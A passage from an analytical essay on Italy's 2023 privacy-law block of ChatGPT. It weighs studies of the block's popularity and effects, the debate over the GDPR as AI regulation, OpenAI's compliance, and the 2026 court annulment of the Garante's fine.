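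Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, concluded that such bans are likely to be unpopular and ineffective. They collected 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on X, formerly Twitter, and used software to classify their tone. The share of negative posts was 34% in the week before the block, 61% during it and 36% in the week after. They also read a random sample of 750 posts, of which 100 argued against the Garante's decision and 52 argued for it.

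The sample suggests that the block was unpopular, at least among people who post on X, but the tone figures are weaker evidence than they look. The software classified posts as negative without identifying their target, so an angry post about OpenAI's use of personal data would also count as negative. The arguments people made are more informative. The most common one supported the block on grounds of privacy and security (28 posts). The main objections were that the block was authoritarian (25), that it would leave Italy behind in technology (22) and that it was pointless to single out ChatGPT when so many other companies already had people's data (22). Only 12 posts complained of harm to businesses.

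Bolici and colleagues' claim that the block was ineffective is harder to accept. They rely on Google searches and on posts about evasion. In their sample, 17 posts explained how to use a VPN to reach ChatGPT, and 14 came from people who said they were doing so. But "VPN" was one of the ten keywords they used to select posts, which inflates the number. More importantly, a block that many people evade can still put pressure on the company, and OpenAI did make the changes that the Garante had required for reopening.

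### Innovation and rights

This evidence doesn't settle whether the block harmed innovation in the longer run, because Bonabi and colleagues' data end four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The effects that worried Salvini, such as founders setting up in other countries or investors avoiding Italian AI companies, would take years to appear and be very hard to trace to the four-week block. Difference-in-differences works best when one thing changes in one place, and much has changed for AI companies throughout Europe since April 2023.

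The studies also leave out the block's benefits. Kreitmeir and Raschky reasonably urge policymakers to consider the economic cost of a ban before imposing it, but nobody has estimated the value of keeping some children away from ChatGPT for a month, or of giving people the right to keep their data out of its training. That right outlasted the block and reached people far beyond Italy, so a study of Italian output would miss most of its value even if somebody could measure it in money.

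The measured harm was small and mostly temporary, so the block is easier to justify than the warnings of April 2023 implied. This has no bearing on whether a deadline would have been enough.

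## Was privacy law standing in for AI regulation?

When Stanzione signed the order, the EU had no law in force specifically on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed one, the AI Act, in April 2021, but the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it. The Garante relied on the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT appeared. Some critics thought the order's real fault was that a privacy authority was trying to regulate AI with a law written for other things.

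### Carriages and seat belts

In the interview that BIIA republished, Floridi said that the Garante was asking for the impossible if it wanted OpenAI to get permission for every public web page in Italian that it trained on, and wanted ChatGPT always to give Italian users correct information. In that case, he said, the law could only be used to ban such systems. He compared this to applying the legislation on carriages to cars. But he stressed the "if", and said he hoped he had misread the Garante.

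Luca Megale, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, also called the GDPR outdated and thought this made the Garante's measures less effective. He considered the proposal too rigid to solve the problem.

The lawyer Lucio Scudiero took the opposite view in the newspaper *Il Foglio* on 1 April. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, Scudiero (2023) wrote that the order had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through data protection law. He also said that Stanzione had in effect granted the moratorium that Elon Musk and others had requested in an open letter a few days earlier. That comparison is loose, because the letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development, whereas Stanzione restricted one company's use of the data of people in one country.

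Two law professors, Finocchiaro and Pollicino (2023), took a middle position in *Intelligenza artificiale, una sfida trans-oceanica e la corsa contro il tempo*. They used an old legal metaphor about whether horses need their own law or the law of animals is enough. They wrote that judges around the world had already applied general law to AI, but that a few questions needed specific rules.

The firmest defence of the Garante came from Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, who teach labour law. In *Generative AI needs more than a light touch* (2023), they pointed out that data protection law was one of the few sets of rules covering the earliest stages of building an AI system. They compared OpenAI to a carmaker that is told by a transport authority that its cars lack seat belts, and stops selling cars in that country instead of adding the belts.

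The two car comparisons rest on different beliefs about whether the Garante's demands could be met. The seat belt comparison assumes they could, because seat belts exist and a carmaker has no excuse for leaving them out. Floridi feared that the Garante was demanding something nobody knew how to make.

Waiting for the AI Act would not have helped much, because the Commission's draft would have done little about any of the four grounds of the order even if it had been in force in March 2023. The Commission had originally treated chatbots as low-risk, as Scudiero noted, and the draft required little more of them than transparency.

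### What the Garante settled for

The conditions that the Garante set on 11 April for ChatGPT's return are the best test of Floridi's fear. Garante Privacy recorded both the conditions and OpenAI's replies in the decision that later imposed the fine. Seven conditions had to be met by 30 April:

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did by 28 April |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
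| Show users this notice before they register or return | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages, and a window for existing users |
| Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users object to such training, if it chose legitimate interest | Added an opt-out form |
| Let people object to the use of data about them that it had obtained elsewhere | Added a form and an email address |
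| Let people correct false information about them, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible | Offered erasure and said it was still studying correction |
| Exclude users who gave their age as under 18 | Excluded those under 13, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |

OpenAI did not have to ask anyone's permission in advance, so Floridi's fear on that point proved unfounded. The Garante allowed OpenAI to choose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on users' data, but reserved the right to examine the choice later. This basis lets a company process personal data without consent, as long as people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. For data from web pages and other outside sources, the Garante asked OpenAI to provide a notice and a way to object.

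He was closer to the truth on accuracy. Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company only to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. But Article 16 gives each person the right to have false data about them corrected, with no exception for technology that cannot do this. The Garante accepted erasure instead. Floridi, whom GPT-4 had described as Belgian, could therefore have asked OpenAI to remove his data but could not have insisted that it get his nationality right. Training spreads what a model learns about a person across its parameters, so OpenAI presumably met many erasure requests by suppressing answers about the person instead of removing the information from the model.

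OpenAI made real changes but did not fully comply, and the Garante compromised in return. It accepted a laxer age check than the one it had ordered and left open whether legitimate interest justified the training. If it had insisted on correction, ChatGPT would probably have stayed offline in Italy for much longer, as Floridi feared. The Garante avoided that by applying the GDPR flexibly.

The two remaining conditions had later deadlines and caused more trouble. One required OpenAI to introduce a proper age verification system by 30 September. In May the company suggested several methods, including credit cards and Italy's public digital identity system, and pointed out that Europe had no agreed approach. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's. On 29 September OpenAI said it would use Yoti, an outside firm that checks identity documents or estimates a person's age from a selfie.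 The estimates had an error of 1.79 years, small enough to spot most eight-year-olds but too large to tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds.

The other condition required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, and to agree the content with the Garante. By the deadline of 15 May, OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two newspapers. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not consulted it first. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, but in June the Garante judged the plans unlikely to reach enough people. It later fined the company partly for this failure.

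### Where the critics had a point

Most of what the Garante asked for was ordinary privacy compliance. A company that collects personal data has to explain why and let people object, whether it is training a chatbot or running a shop.

The age check is different because it was meant to address what a chatbot tells children, which would be a worry even if OpenAI deleted every conversation immediately and never trained on any of them. The case for an immediate stop rests mainly on protecting children, so the most urgent reason for the order had the least to do with privacy. On this point, the critics were right that privacy law was standing in for a law on AI.

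Italy has since passed such a law, Law 132 of September 2025, which requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). This history fits Finocchiaro and Pollicino's position well, because the general law was adequate for most of the dispute and Italy eventually added a specific rule on children's use of AI.

### The fine and its annulment

The investigation that the Garante opened in March 2023 lasted another year and a half. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma lists the violations that the Garante had found:

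- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the leak of 20 March 2023.
- It had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign required in April 2023.

The charge about training is milder than it first looks. The Garante faulted OpenAI for an avoidable failure to settle on a legal basis beforehand. It did not find that training could never have a legal basis. Inaccuracy, one of the four grounds of the 2023 order, is not among the charges, though it may have been one of the continuing matters that the Garante passed to Ireland.

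OpenAI challenged the decision in court on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The campaign had been on hold since the company filed its challenge. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. The judge reasoned as follows:

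1. In cross-border cases, the one-stop-shop rule makes the authority of a company's main or only EU base the lead authority.
2. The GDPR does not explain what happens if a company acquires such a base in the middle of a case. The European Data Protection Board dealt with this in an opinion of 2019, under which pending cases pass to the new lead authority. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance.
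3. A case remains pending until an authority makes a final decision.
4. The Garante lawfully opened its formal proceedings for a fine in January 2024. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company on 15 February 2024, and the Garante did not make its final decision until November.
5. It should therefore have handed the case to Ireland in February.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were over before 15 February, and had sent Ireland only those it considered continuing. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction. The board had written that its opinion concerned "mainly" continuing violations, which implied that it also covered others. A court would also have to examine the violations to learn whether they had ended, and it should know which authority is competent before doing so. The judge also noted that other national authorities with cases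 against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

The annulment did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge did not rule on the 2023 order or examine the other nine grounds, which included complaints that the fine was unfair and the campaign disproportionate. If anything, the judge's reasoning supports the Garante's competence in 2023, since it accepts that even the proceedings opened in January 2024 were lawful. The annulment is therefore not evidence for either side about whether the block was proportionate.

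### Can Ireland take over?

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to deal with the alleged violations, so that the case "merely changes hands". Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, a data protection lawyer, doubt this in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that a lead authority gets its powers from the company's base in its country. Ireland may therefore have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, in which case nobody can punish that conduct.

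The leak is their best example. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that OpenAI had 72 hours to notify the authorities. If that period began on 20 March 2023, it ended the day before OpenAI founded its Irish company. Under the board's opinion, however, a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, which suggests that the Irish authority would also handle earlier events. Christakis and Monga are right that the point is unsettled, and they suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to decide it.

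The answer may not be known for some time. The Garante could appeal the annulment of its fine to Italy's Court of Cassation, but in November 2026 the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) listed no appeal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found in March that no other European authority, including Ireland's, had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

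The fine was annulled because of how the GDPR divides work between national authorities, which could also have happened in a case unrelated to AI. The annulment therefore gives little support to Megale's claim that an outdated GDPR makes enforcement ineffective. The law has had more effect on AI where regulators used it to negotiate. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. The Irish authority obtained those changes without blocking Facebook or Instagram, which bears on whether the Garante needed to act as it did. But the Irish authority had the advantage of stepping in before the training, whereas ChatGPT had been running for four months when the Garante acted.

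PPC Land reported in June 2026 that the European Commission had proposed amending the GDPR to recognize legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. If the EU adopts the amendment, it will have conceded that the GDPR needed some adapting to AI, but not that the law was useless.

### Who regulates AI in Italy now?

The AI Act requires each member state to name authorities to enforce it. Stanzione wanted the Garante to have this role in Italy, but parliament chose the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Article 20 of the 2025 law names both agencies and preserves the Garante's existing powers, according to the parliamentary record of the Senato (2025). Unlike the Garante, both agencies answer to the government, so Altman's remark about deferring to the Italian government would be more accurate if one of them ordered the block today.

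Orlando and Zampone (2026) report in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* that, under a draft decree, ACN would supervise AI products on the market and AgID would oversee the bodies that certify them. Financial regulators would cover high-risk AI in their own sectors, and the Garante would help supervise high-risk systems used in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes. The government gave the draft preliminary approval on 9 June 2026, and parliament was still considering it when the Garante issued an opinion on 29 July (Garante Privacy 2026). None of these bodies would have general supervision of chatbots, and the AI Act leaves the general-purpose models behind chatbots mainly to the European Commission.

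The Garante still regulates chatbots through the GDPR. In early 2025 it limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which people had downloaded millions of times within days, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The AI Act was already law by then, though most of its obligations did not yet apply. Later that year the Garante used the same kind of measure against the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people.

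Italy's block on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, more than a year after it began. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes this to the service's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. ChatGPT returned after four weeks because OpenAI negotiated, so the length of such a block depends heavily on how the company responds.

The Garante could act alone against DeepSeek because DeepSeek, like OpenAI in March 2023, had no base in the EU. About a dozen European authorities are also investigating DeepSeek. Christakis and Monga warn that, under the Rome court's reasoning, the company could defeat all the pending cases by establishing itself in one member state before the authorities reach a decision. To restrict ChatGPT again under the GDPR, the Garante would now normally have to go through the Irish data protection authority or take a temporary urgent measure under Article 66.
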